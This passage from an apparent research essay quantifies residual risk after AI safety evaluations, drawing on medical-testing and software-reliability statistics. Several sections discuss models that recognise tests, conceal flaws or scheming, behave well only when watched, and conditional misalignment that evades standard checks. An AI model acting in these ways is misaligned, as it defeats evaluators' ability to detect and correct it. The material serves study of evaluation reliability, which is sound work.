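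Testing on more models with planted flaws narrows the statistical uncertainty but does not show whether those flaws resemble the ones that arise in training. With 59 catches out of 59, a developer could put β below 5% for flaws planted in the same way, but would still need a separate argument that flaws arising in its own training are no harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing methods on many types of planted-flaw model, since nobody knows which type best resembles future systems. A cautious developer would base its estimate of β on the type its methods handle worst. In AuditBench, that would mean using the 22.2% success rate rather than the 51.3%. Even this estimate would not be an upper limit on β, because a flaw that arose in training could be harder to detect than any planted one.

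## How does uncertainty about the false-negative rate carry through to residual risk?

A developer that has tested its evaluation on models with planted flaws will seldom have a single value for β. It may be able to defend only a range, such as 5% to 50%. With more data, it might have a probability distribution over β. Or it might have only a bound, such as a 95% probability that β is below 26%. Each of these requires a different calculation of residual risk, and one common shortcut underestimates that risk.

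### Only a range

The residual risk ρ rises with β, so the ends of the range for β give the ends of the range for ρ. In the running example, 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and 855 safe models pass. If β is 5%, 5 unsafe models pass, so ρ is 5 out of 860, or 0.58%. If β is 50%, 50 unsafe models pass, so ρ is 50 out of 905, or 5.5%.

The false-positive rate α may be uncertain too. If it could be anything from 1% to 20%, the range for ρ widens slightly, to between 0.56% and 6.5%, assuming that any value of β can occur with any value of α. But a stricter pass mark lowers β and raises α. If both ranges come from uncertainty about how strict the evaluation is, a high β comes with a low α, and ρ lies between 0.69% and 5.3%.

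Economists call this approach partial identification. As Manski (2020) describes it in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, analysts make only assumptions they find credible and work out the range of answers that the data then allow. Stronger assumptions narrow the range, and analysts usually make them strong enough to produce a single estimate. Manski and Molinari applied partial identification to covid-19 infections in Illinois, assuming among other things that untested people were infected at a lower rate than tested people. They found that between 0.4% and 52.5% of the state's population had been infected by 24 April 2020. A narrower range would have required an assumption that the evidence did not support.

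Manski also bounded the predictive values of covid-19 antibody tests, meaning the probabilities that a positive or a negative result is correct. The probability that a negative result is wrong is the medical counterpart of ρ. As *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) recounts, Manski took the test's error rates as known and let the prevalence vary within bounds, but noted that the method also works with bounds on the error rates. For AI evaluations, the error rates are usually the harder part. With π at 10% and α at 5%, the range for ρ narrows as a developer adds assumptions about β:

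| Assumption added | Range for ρ |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 10.5% |
| Unsafe models are no likelier to pass than safe ones | 0% to 10% |
| The evaluation catches at least half of unsafe models | 0% to 5.5% |
| It also misses at least 5% of them | 0.58% to 5.5% |

A developer might defend the last assumption by pointing out that the evaluation misses 5% of planted flaws and arguing that flaws arising in training are no easier to find. If a critic rejects an assumption, the table shows the range that remains without it. Most of the dispute will be about the third row, because only that row brings the upper end of the range well below the prior.

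People who receive a range tend to take the middle as the best estimate, but the range alone doesn't justify this. The midpoint between 5% and 50% is 27.5%, which gives a residual risk of 3.1%. Someone who thinks in ratios would instead use the geometric mean, 15.8%, and get 1.8%. Either choice adds a belief about which values of β are more likely, and the developer who offered only a range has declined to state one. Manski calls reporting exact figures on such weak foundations "incredible certitude". One of his examples is the US Food and Drug Administration, which calculated predictive values for antibody tests by assuming that 5% of the population had been infected, while acknowledging that nobody knew the true figure.

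### A full distribution

Suppose the developer considers β equally likely to be 5% or 50%. In *On Uncertainty in Medical Testing*, Winkler and Smith (2004) show that for one patient and one test result, the residual risk can be stated as a single number instead of a distribution, and that the error rates affect this number only through their averages.

The reasoning takes two steps. The probability that the model is unsafe and passes is π times β if we know β. If we don't, we average πβ over the possible values of β, which gives π times the mean of β. The same argument gives (1 − π) times one minus the mean of α for a safe model that passes. Writing E for the mean:

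ρ = πE(β) / (πE(β) + (1 − π)(1 − E(α)))

This is the original formula with means in place of known rates. In the running example, the mean of β is 27.5% and the residual risk is 3.1%. A developer who knew for certain that β was 27.5% would get the same answer.

Some medical researchers drew a more pessimistic conclusion from uncertain error rates. Winkler and Smith cite one who thought predictive values might be useless for individual patients, and two others who imagined a patient asking for a 95% confidence interval around his own probability of disease. That interval ran from 43% to 89%. Winkler and Smith reply that the patient's probability of disease is 68%, and that the interval shows how much this figure could change if the prevalence and error rates were known precisely. That may be a good reason to collect more data, but until then the patient should act on 68%.

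The rule depends on β being independent of whether this particular model is unsafe. If models that are more likely to be unsafe are also more likely to pass the evaluation when unsafe, the average of πβ is larger than the product of the averages, and the rule understates the risk.

The mean of β is enough to calculate residual risk only for one model and one pass. Suppose two models from the running example pass the same evaluation. If β were known to be 27.5%, the chance that both are unsafe would be about one in 1,030. If β is equally likely to be 5% or 50%, its mean is the same, but the chance rises to about one in 620, because if β is high, it is high for both models. A developer that relies on one evaluation for a series of releases therefore needs to know how uncertain β is, as well as its mean.

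### The averaging error

A simulation that draws many values of β from its distribution, calculates ρ for each and takes the average gives the wrong answer. The error is easiest to see with a higher prior. Suppose π is 50% and α is 5%, with β again equally likely to be 5% or 50%. The residual risk is 5.0% at the lower value of β and 34.5% at the higher one, for an average of 19.7%. The mean rule gives the correct figure, 22.4%.

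To see why, imagine 1,000 models tested under each possibility:

| | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| β is 5% | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| β is 50% | 250 | 475 | 725 |
| Both together | 275 | 950 | 1,225 |

Of the 1,225 passes, 275 (22.4%) are by unsafe models. More of the passes occur when β is 50%, because a weak evaluation passes more unsafe models. A pass is therefore evidence that β is high. The two values of β were equally likely before the result, but after a pass the probability that β is 50% is 725 out of 1,225, or 59%. The naive average leaves this probability at 50%.

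When β is the only uncertain rate, this mistake always understates the residual risk. The error is largest for the models that assessors already had most reason to worry about. In the running example it is negligible, since the naive average is 3.05% and the correct figure is 3.12%. With a prior of 90% it is serious, since the naive average is 57% and the correct figure is 72%.

Winkler and Smith had encountered the same error in a real case. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a rare enzyme deficiency in an experimental programme that had screened about 13,000 newborns, though she turned out not to have it. Nobody knew the false-positive rate precisely because there had been no earlier false positives. Given her positive result, the correct probability that Casey had the deficiency was 5%, but averaging over the original distribution for the false-positive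 rate gave 14%. The error went in the opposite direction here because the result was positive and the uncertain quantity was the false-positive rate.

To simulate correctly, the analyst weights each draw by the probability of a pass under that draw, πβ + (1 − π)(1 − α). In the example, the weights are 0.5 and 0.725, and the weighted average of 5.0% and 34.5% is 22.4%. The mean rule gives the same figure with less work, but the weighted simulation also shows the spread of possible values of ρ.

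### Estimating the error rates and the prevalence together

A distribution for β usually comes from a small number of trials on cases whose true condition is known. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) shows how to combine such trials with the results of the test in use. It reanalyses an early covid-19 survey of Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,330 people tested positive for antibodies. The survey's original estimate was that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected.

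Gelman and Carpenter's model treats the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity as unknown. It gives each a prior distribution and updates all three together using the survey's counts and two sets of test results: 399 correct out of 401 people known not to have the antibodies, and 103 correct out of 122 people known to have them. The resulting 95% interval for the prevalence is 0% to 1.8%. Two errors in 401 suggest a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but they are also compatible with a rate of 1.5%, which would produce about 50 false positives among the 3,330 people surveyed.

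In an AI evaluation, the planted-flaw models correspond to the people known to have antibodies. Suppose there are ten such models and the evaluation catches them all. If every value of β seemed equally likely beforehand, the updated mean of β is one in twelve, or 8.3%, and the residual risk in the running example is 0.97%. Winkler and Smith use the Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, which puts more weight on values near 0% and 100%. With that prior, the updated mean is 4.5% and the residual risk is 0.53%. With only ten models, the choice of prior, which few readers of a safety case would notice, changes the residual risk by almost a factor of two.

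These figures also depend on the evaluated model having the same β as the planted-flaw models. Gelman and Carpenter drop the equivalent assumption in a second analysis, where a test's error rates can differ between studies. They had 13 studies of specificity but only three of sensitivity, too few to show how much sensitivity varies. With weak assumptions about that variation, the upper end of the interval for prevalence rose to 16%, even though only 1.5% of the sample had tested positive. A prevalence that high would mean the test had missed nearly everyone who had been infected. When they assumed that sensitivity varies only modestly between studies, the interval narrowed to between 0.1% and 2.1%.

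AI developers are in a similar position when they generalise from a few types of planted flaw to a flaw that arose in training. Success rates differ widely across AuditBench's four types of model but give little evidence of how much harder a fifth type might be to audit, so the distribution for β will depend largely on an assumption about how much the types vary. Gelman and Carpenter still defend the method, arguing that any reasonable analysis of the same data would depend on such an assumption, whether or not the analysts stated it.

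Results from the evaluation in use can't replace trials on known cases, because different combinations of prevalence and β can produce the same pass rate. In the running example, 87.5% of models pass. With α at 5%, a developer who observed only this pass rate could explain it with a prevalence of 8.3% and a β of 5% (a residual risk of 0.48%), a prevalence of 10% and a β of 20% (2.3%), or a prevalence of 16.7% and a β of 50% (9.5%).

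In this list a higher β always comes with a higher prevalence, so the two are no longer independent and the simple mean rule fails. If the three explanations are equally likely, the rule gives a residual risk of 3.4%. The correct method averages the product πβ over the three and divides by the pass rate, which gives 4.1%.

### A bound and a doubt

Many experts would hesitate to give a full distribution for β but would commit to one statement, such as being 95% sure that β is below some bound b. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) analyse what follows from such a statement in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. Their example is the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor whose main protection system ran on software. The system was originally required to fail on no more than one in 10,000 of the occasions when it was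 needed. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, and a review found that one in 1,000 would be enough. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of the stronger figure, they could safely treat the weaker one as true.

Bishop and colleagues work out when this is valid. The statement "I am 95% sure that β is at most b" leaves open how β is distributed below b and how it is distributed above. To get the highest possible mean, put the whole 95% at b itself and the remaining 5% at β = 100%, an evaluation that every unsafe model passes. Therefore:

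mean of β ≤ 0.95b + 0.05

This limit on the mean of β also limits the residual risk, by the mean rule. The evaluation caught all ten models with planted flaws, which gave an upper bound of 26% on β. If the developer is 95% sure that β is no higher than this bound, the mean of β is at most 29.7%, and the residual risk in the running example is at most 3.4%.

| Bound b, held with 95% probability | Highest possible mean of β | Residual risk is at most |
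|---|---|---|
| 26% | 29.7% | 3.4% |
| 14% | 18.3% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 9.75% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 5.95% | 0.69% |
| 0% | 5% | 0.58% |

The last row shows the lowest residual risk that a developer can guarantee. Even a developer who is 95% sure that the evaluation never misses an unsafe model can't guarantee a residual risk below 0.58%, because the remaining 5% of probability could all be on the evaluation missing every unsafe model. With 99% certainty, this floor falls to 0.12%. Once b is down to a few percent, lowering it further does little to reduce the risk that can be guaranteed, and the developer needs to be more confident in the bound instead. At Sizewell, an expert who believed the true figure was below one in 10,000 would have had to be 99.91% sure of that belief to treat one in 1,000 as a safe assumption.

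Bishop and colleagues themselves consider the rule too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior beliefs alone, but its bound tightens quickly with evidence. An expert who is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands can at first guarantee only that the failure probability is at most 1.05%. After 50 demands without a failure, that bound drops to 0.057%. In an AI evaluation, catching an unsafe model is equivalent to a demand without a failure, and a single catch proves that the evaluation does not miss everything. But the result holds only if the demands are representative of real use. If the 5% doubt is mainly that real flaws may be unlike planted ones, catching 50 more planted flaws will barely reduce it.

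A developer can also reduce the conservatism by stating more of its beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) treats the general case, in which an assessor gives probabilities for several intervals and finds the worst distribution that fits all of them. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that β is below 26% and 50% sure that it is below 10%. The worst distribution then puts 50% of the probability at β = 10%, 45% at 26% and 5% at 100%. Its mean is 21.7%, and the limit on the residual risk falls from 3.4% to 2.5%.

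Salako and Muhammad stress that an assumption is conservative only relative to a particular claim. A high β is the cautious assumption when the claim is that a passing model is safe. But a low β is the cautious assumption when a developer argues that a model failed by mistake and is probably safe, because a failure is stronger evidence of danger when the evaluation catches more unsafe models.

### Confidence and credence

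The conservative rule needs a *credence*, meaning how strongly somebody believes that β is below 26%. The calculation from ten planted-flaw models produced a 95% confidence bound, which means that the method, used repeatedly, gives bounds at or above the true β at least 95% of the time. The bound doesn't take into account how plausible low and high values of β were before the trial, as a credence must.

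Suppose a sceptic initially gives a 90% probability to β being 30% and a 10% probability to it being 5%. An evaluation with a β of 30% has a 2.8% chance of catching ten models out of ten, while one with a β of 5% has a 60% chance. After seeing ten catches, the sceptic should still give the higher value a probability of 30%. The 95% confidence bound is 26% as before, but the sceptic's credence that β is below it is only 70%. Someone who initially considered every value of β equally likely would have a credence of about 96%, so they could safely treat the confidence bound as a 95% credence.

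Doubts about a test method's assumptions should lower confidence in its result. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a system that completes 4,602 test demands without failing, which supports a failure probability below one in 1,000 at 99% confidence. That calculation assumes that the test cases represent real use and that whoever checks the results never overlooks a failure. An assessor who is unsure of either assumption should be less than 99% sure of the conclusion, though how much less is generally a matter of expert judgement.

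For planted-flaw models, the most doubtful assumption is that the evaluation catches real flaws as often as planted ones. Suppose the developer gives this assumption a probability of 80%, and is 95% sure of the 26% bound if it holds. If it does not hold, the trial may provide no information about β, so the developer's credence in the bound is only certain to be at least 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. With the remaining 24% as doubt, the conservative rule gives a mean β of up to 43.8% and a residual risk of up to 4.9%, compared with 3.4% under the original 95% confidence in the bound. The increase comes entirely from the judgement about whether the planted flaws are representative, since the trial data are the same.

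### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, reach a similar floor from a different direction. They consider scientific reports that give a very low probability for a catastrophe, such as the destruction of the Earth by a particle accelerator. Such a report really gives the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is:

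P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is about one in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of a flawed argument, which the report's estimate left out.

The floor of 0.58% has the same structure. The first term is zero because the evaluation misses nothing if the developer's analysis is correct. The second term is the probability that the analysis is wrong and every unsafe model passes, multiplied by the 10.5% residual risk in that case. The pass raises this probability from 5% to 5.55%, and 5.55% of 10.5% is 0.58%. Using the original 5% would give 0.52% and repeat the averaging error.

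Ord and colleagues collect evidence that flawed arguments are common even where people take care. One statistical model of medical journals implied that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss a safety analysis for an American particle accelerator that took about 30 steps to reach its conclusion. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would leave a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, far above the analysis's own risk estimate of less than two in a billion per year. Two researchers did find a flaw in the safety argument, after the accelerator had been running for five years. Industries with long experience of safety analysis have had worse failures. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where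 thorough and costly assessment failed.

Doubt about an evaluation's analysis matters far more when the claimed risk is very small. Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, an unreliable analysis could just as well overstate the risk as understate it. But when an analysis gives a figure close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the analysis pushes the estimate up. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an evaluation's analysis is worthless, in which case the risk is still the 10% prior. A claimed residual risk of 2.3% then becomes 2.4%, while a claimed residual risk of one in a million becomes about one in 1,000.

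The possibility of a mistake in the analysis limits how low a residual risk an evaluation can support in practice. A developer who reports a residual risk of one in a million is also claiming that the chance of a serious mistake in the analysis is tiny, and the record that Ord and colleagues describe makes that hard to believe. The mistake could be in the arithmetic, the scoring software, or the assumptions that test runs are independent and that planted flaws can stand in for real ones.

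Ord and colleagues' main remedy is to add a second, independent argument. They praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for giving separate reasons why any black holes it made would be harmless, so that a later reason still holds if an earlier one fails. Two independent arguments, each with a 5% chance of being unsound, have a 0.25% chance of both being unsound. For an AI model, the second argument might rest on monitoring or on limits to what the model can access. Another evaluation would help much less if it used the same kind of planted-flaw model to estimate its β, because one wrong assumption about those models would undermine both arguments.

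## What if the most dangerous models are the likeliest to pass?

Two evaluations can also both miss the same unsafe model because some unsafe models are much harder to catch than others. Almost any competent test will catch a model that misbehaves whenever it gets the chance, but a model that behaves well under test conditions and badly elsewhere will usually pass. A pass therefore mostly rules out the models that are easy to catch, and a single average β does not show this.

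### Two kinds of unsafe model

Suppose that 80 of the 100 unsafe models in the running example are openly unsafe, and the evaluation misses 5% of them. The other 20 hide the dangerous property during testing, and the evaluation misses 90% of them. The split and both rates are hypothetical. The last column adds a second evaluation with the same error rates.

| | Before testing | Pass one test | Pass two tests |
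|---|---|---|---|
| Openly unsafe models | 80 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Concealing models | 20 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Safe models | 900 | 855 | 812 |
| Residual risk | 10% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The evaluation misses 22 of the 100 unsafe models, so its average β is 22%. That average is enough to correctly calculate the residual risk for one model after one pass, which is close to the running example's 2.3%. But concealing models make up 82% of the unsafe models that pass, compared with 20% of all unsafe models tested.

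A model that behaves well when it seems to be under test may also behave well when staff seem to be watching, so later safeguards that depend on seeing it misbehave are less likely to catch it.

A developer whose planted-flaw models are all openly unsafe will measure a β of 5% and report a residual risk of 0.58%, less than a quarter of the true figure.

### A second test of the same sort

A developer who doubts a pass may test again. In the table, the errors of the two evaluations are independent within each kind of model, so a concealing model has a 90% chance of passing the second evaluation regardless of its first result. A second pass lowers the residual risk only from 2.5% to 2.0%. The first evaluation caught 78 of 100 unsafe models, but the second catches only about a quarter of the remaining 22.

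A developer who treats the two tests as fully independent will multiply 22% by 22%, expect about five unsafe models to pass both, and report a residual risk of 0.6%. In fact about 16 pass both. The difference comes from how much β varies between unsafe models. Writing E for the mean over unsafe models and Var for the variance, the probability that an unsafe model passes two such tests is:

E(β²) = E(β)² + Var(β)

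In the example, this is 0.048 + 0.116, or 16.4%. The variance contributes more than twice as much as the term the developer calculated. Multiplying the average rates is correct only if every unsafe model has the same β.

The gap widens with more tests. After ten passes, multiplying the averages gives a residual risk of about one in 20 million, while the true figure is 1.3%. Nearly all of that comes from concealing models, so the answer depends on how common they were to begin with:

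| Concealing models, as a share of all models | ρ after one pass | ρ after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.58% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 4.8% |

In every row, 10% of all models are unsafe. A second test cuts the risk by a factor of almost 20 if none of the unsafe models conceals anything, but barely reduces it if half of them do.

### How often models recognise a test

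A model could have a β as high as 90% if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measured this ability at the UK AI Security Institute in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers confirmed no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers judged all those they checked to be false alarms.

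Some of the models did suspect a test. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility unprompted in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned in writing first. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. These mentions don't necessarily mean that the models acted on their suspicion. Souly and colleagues report that models often went on to do the task and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

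Even a model that did act on its suspicions would need to have them nearly every time. Suppose that an unsafe model does harm in a share p of the runs it takes to be real and never in runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share w of the test runs, at random, its chance of passing n runs without doing harm is:

(1 − p(1 − w))^n

With p at 1% and 300 runs, the miss probability is 4.9% if the model recognises none of the tests. It rises to 15% if the model recognises 36.3% of them, 74% if it recognises 90%, and 97% if it recognises 99%. Test awareness at the rates Sonnet 4.5 voiced it would weaken the evaluation but not make it useless.

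However, the rates at which models mentioned being tested probably understate how often they could recognise a test. When the researchers asked models directly which transcripts came from an evaluation, the models identified the sabotage scenarios with high accuracy, often because the stakes were unusually high. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. Recognition also probably depends on the scenario, so a model may recognise every run of one scenario as a test and no runs of another. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it. The clean result is much weaker evidence against a model of that kind than against one that takes every opportunity for sabotage, for which it is good evidence.

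Researchers can also look for awareness in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's automated investigator scored each transcript on whether the model internally treats the situation as a test and "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". By this measure, awareness affected 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the 43% implies a higher or lower β.

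OpenAI sees the same upward trend. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report on OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), the company wrote that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, and that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. A false-negative rate measured on last year's models may therefore be too low for this year's.

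Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in a safety evaluation with the same models in comparable real use. The evaluation tested whether programming agents respected warnings. All six did worse in the evaluation, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, Infobae reports. Depending on the model, they voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

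The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Stating that the agent was under evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct or the incorrect objective changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

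For these six models, the evaluation would have produced false alarms more readily than false passes. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample. But the experiment also shows that knowing a test's purpose can improve a model's score, and an unsafe model would need such an improvement to pass.

### Clean results on standard tests

Developers can change test results through training without knowing whether they have changed the model's behaviour outside the tests. In 2025 OpenAI trained two models to reason about a set of rules against scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test cases for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI cautioned that rare but serious failures remained and that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have confounded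 the results. The same drop could appear if the training removed the tendency to scheme, which would lower the prior probability π, or if it mainly taught the models to behave well in tests, which would raise β.

A model can also be hard to catch even when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Such training can make a model misbehave broadly, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers tried three previously proposed remedies: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training the model on harmless examples afterwards, and rewording the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seemed acceptable.

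All three remedies could produce clean results on standard tests, but misbehaviour returned when the test questions shared features with the bad training examples. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but this rose to 25.0% when the questions came with instructions that resembled the coding examples. With only 20% insecure code in the mix, the rate with those instructions was still 22.3%.

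The effect on β is large. Suppose an evaluation samples 20 independent answers and passes a model if none is misaligned. A model with a misalignment rate of 0.4% on the standard questions has a 92% chance of passing. If the same model has a misalignment rate of 25.0% on the altered questions, its chance of passing on them is 0.3%. These rates are as far apart as those of the two kinds of unsafe model in the example, but here the difference comes from the questions alone.

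Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small-scale and artificial, and their results do not show how often this happens in commercial models. They found that the remedies reduced misbehaviour even with the cues present, so developers may still benefit from using them. But they point out that any bad examples in ordinary training data would also be mixed with a great many harmless ones, one of the conditions that produced the effect.

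### Models that behave alike under testing

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that no test of behaviour alone can establish that a model is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended standards in every situation. The argument has three assumptions:

- The testers observe only a finite set of interactions.
- A model's behaviour can depend on cues that are correlated with being tested.
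- There are two possible models, one aligned and one not, that behave identically in all the tested interactions and differently elsewhere.

Any given set of test results is then equally likely from either model, so no rule for interpreting the results can tell the models apart better than chance. This holds whether the second model recognises tests and exploits them or merely depends on a feature the tests happen to share.

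Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a toy world in which an agent must get past lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails around the bridge, but only half of the layouts in deployment do. One agent always avoids the lava and another takes a dangerous shortcut wherever guardrails are scarce, yet both pass all 1,000 tests.

The proof is valid, but it depends mainly on its third assumption, that an unsafe twin of the safe model is possible. The assumption doesn't specify how probable the twin is, and residual risk depends on that probability. If the 20 concealing models in the example are perfect twins of safe ones, they pass each test exactly as often as safe models do. One pass still lowers the residual risk from 10% to 2.6%, because it removes 76 of the 80 openly unsafe models. More passes lower it towards 2.2%, or 20 out of 920, but no amount of testing of this kind can lower it below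 that. If only one model in 10,000 were such a twin, the lower limit would be about 0.01%.

The argument therefore rules out certainty, but Santos-Grueiro says explicitly that behavioural tests can still be informative. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to comply when its prompts clearly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently otherwise. The experiment shows that such models can exist, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary training produces them. A developer who claims that passed tests have verified a model's alignment cannot answer this argument, but one who claims a residual risk of 2.5% can do so by defending an estimate of how common concealment is.

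### Making tests harder to recognise

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how differently a model can behave in tests and in use. Let Z be everything the model can observe, and let R record whether it is in a test or in use, with each equally likely. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. For any kind of behaviour, the difference between its frequency in tests and its frequency in use is at most:

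√(2 × I(Z; R))

If the available cues let a model guess correctly at most 60% of the time whether a run is a test, its misbehaviour rate can be at most 20 percentage points lower in tests than in real use. A model that misbehaves in 30% of real runs must then misbehave in at least 10% of test runs, and a few dozen test runs would almost certainly expose it. But a model that misbehaves in 5% of real runs could behave perfectly in every test. If the best guess is right 99% of the time, the limit rises to 98 points, which rules out almost nothing. Realistic tests are therefore most useful against frequent misbehaviour.

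Souly and colleagues made their simulation more realistic by copying the tools and working patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On ordinary programming tasks, most of the models did no better than chance at telling simulated transcripts from real ones, and the best was right 62% of the time. Models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios because the tasks were unusual. Souly and colleagues argue that this may be unavoidable, but that it matters less if the model would meet the same tasks in real use, where they would make it equally suspicious.

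Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a model can detect even a simulation built from anonymised real conversations if the simulated responses from its tools are inconsistent.

### Tests that fail for different reasons

The indistinguishability argument does not cover tests that examine a model's internal representations, because two models that behave identically in every test may still differ internally. In practice, these tests have error rates too. Santos-Grueiro notes that researchers still cannot reliably tell whether an internal feature reflects robust alignment or a superficial habit. In AuditBench, several tools that examined models' internals performed worse than the best conversational tool.

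A test of internals can be worth adding even if it isn't very accurate, provided it fails for different reasons than the behavioural test. Suppose it misses 40% of unsafe models, whether concealing or openly unsafe, and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. Its β is nearly twice the behavioural test's average, and so is its false-positive rate. But it passes only about seven of the 18 concealing models that passed the behavioural test. Adding it cuts the residual risk from 2.5% to 1.1%, whereas repeating the behavioural test would have cut it only to 2.0%. This assumes that concealing models are no harder to catch by testing internals than openly unsafe ones, which the developer would have to show.

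Using AI models to check other AI models can introduce a common cause of failure. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's warning that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. Two evaluations graded by models from the tested model's family may therefore miss the same things, even if different teams wrote the questions.

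If a developer doesn't know how the errors of two tests are related, the only safe assumption is that every unsafe model that passes the first also passes the second, where the error rates allow it. Two tests with an average β of 22% each could then have a combined β of 22%, and the second would add no guaranteed protection. To justify a lower combined β, the developer can run both tests on the same planted-flaw models and count how many pass both. The set has to include models that conceal their flaws, and it has to be large. With 20 models, about one would pass both tests if the tests were independent, and about three would in the two-kind example. But even if the tests were independent, three or more would pass both about 7% of the time.

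## Where can the prior probability that a model is unsafe come from?

The residual risk depends on the prior, however well a developer measures its evaluation's error rates. With the running example's error rates, raising the prior from 1% to 50% increases the residual risk about 80-fold, from 0.2% to 17.4%. Raising β from 5% to 50% at a prior of 10% increases the residual risk only about tenfold. When the prior is small, the residual risk is nearly proportional to it, so a developer who sets the prior ten times too low will report a residual risk about ten times too low.

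An AI developer has to estimate the prior probability that a model is unsafe from the record of earlier models, the share of models that fail the evaluation, or expert judgement, whereas a doctor can often look up how common a disease is.

### Earlier models

Suppose a developer has released 20 models and none has turned out to be unsafe. These models are a reference class, a group of past cases used to judge a new one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from such a record, adds one imaginary safe case and one imaginary unsafe case, which gives a prior of 1 in 22, or 4.5%. But the developer might think only the last three models resemble the new one. The same rule then gives 1 in 5, or 20%. After a pass, the residual risk is 1.0% with the wider class and 5.0% with the narrower one. The record doesn't show which class is right.

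For dangerous capabilities, both classes may be misleading, because each generation of models is more capable than the last, and the earlier models may have been safe only because they weren't capable enough to be dangerous. If scores on a hacking test have risen by about ten points per generation, and the last model was 12 points below the danger threshold, the next should score about two points below it. If the error in such forecasts has a standard deviation of five points, there is a 34% chance that the new model is over the threshold. With that prior, the residual risk after a pass is 10%, ten times the figure from counting all 20 models.

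An experiment in *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) suggests how far a class average can be from an individual model's result. Lorenz and Fritz took published success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks, hid one result at a time, and had panels of language models predict it from the rest. Predicting the average of the other agents was wrong by 12 to 20 percentage points. Panels built on two leading models, which were told which agents and tasks were involved, were wrong by only 4.5 to 6.1 points. Without that information, their predictions were little better than noise. On one set of tasks, the largest deviation came where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent shown to the panel, as a new frontier model often does.

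These methods need a measured trend, which developers may have for hacking skill but seldom have for a disposition to deceive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no historical analogues and that near misses are poorly documented. It is also doubtful that the earlier models are correctly labeled as safe. A developer believes they were safe because they passed evaluations and caused no known harm, but a model that concealed its flaws could have the same record.

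### Correcting the fail rate

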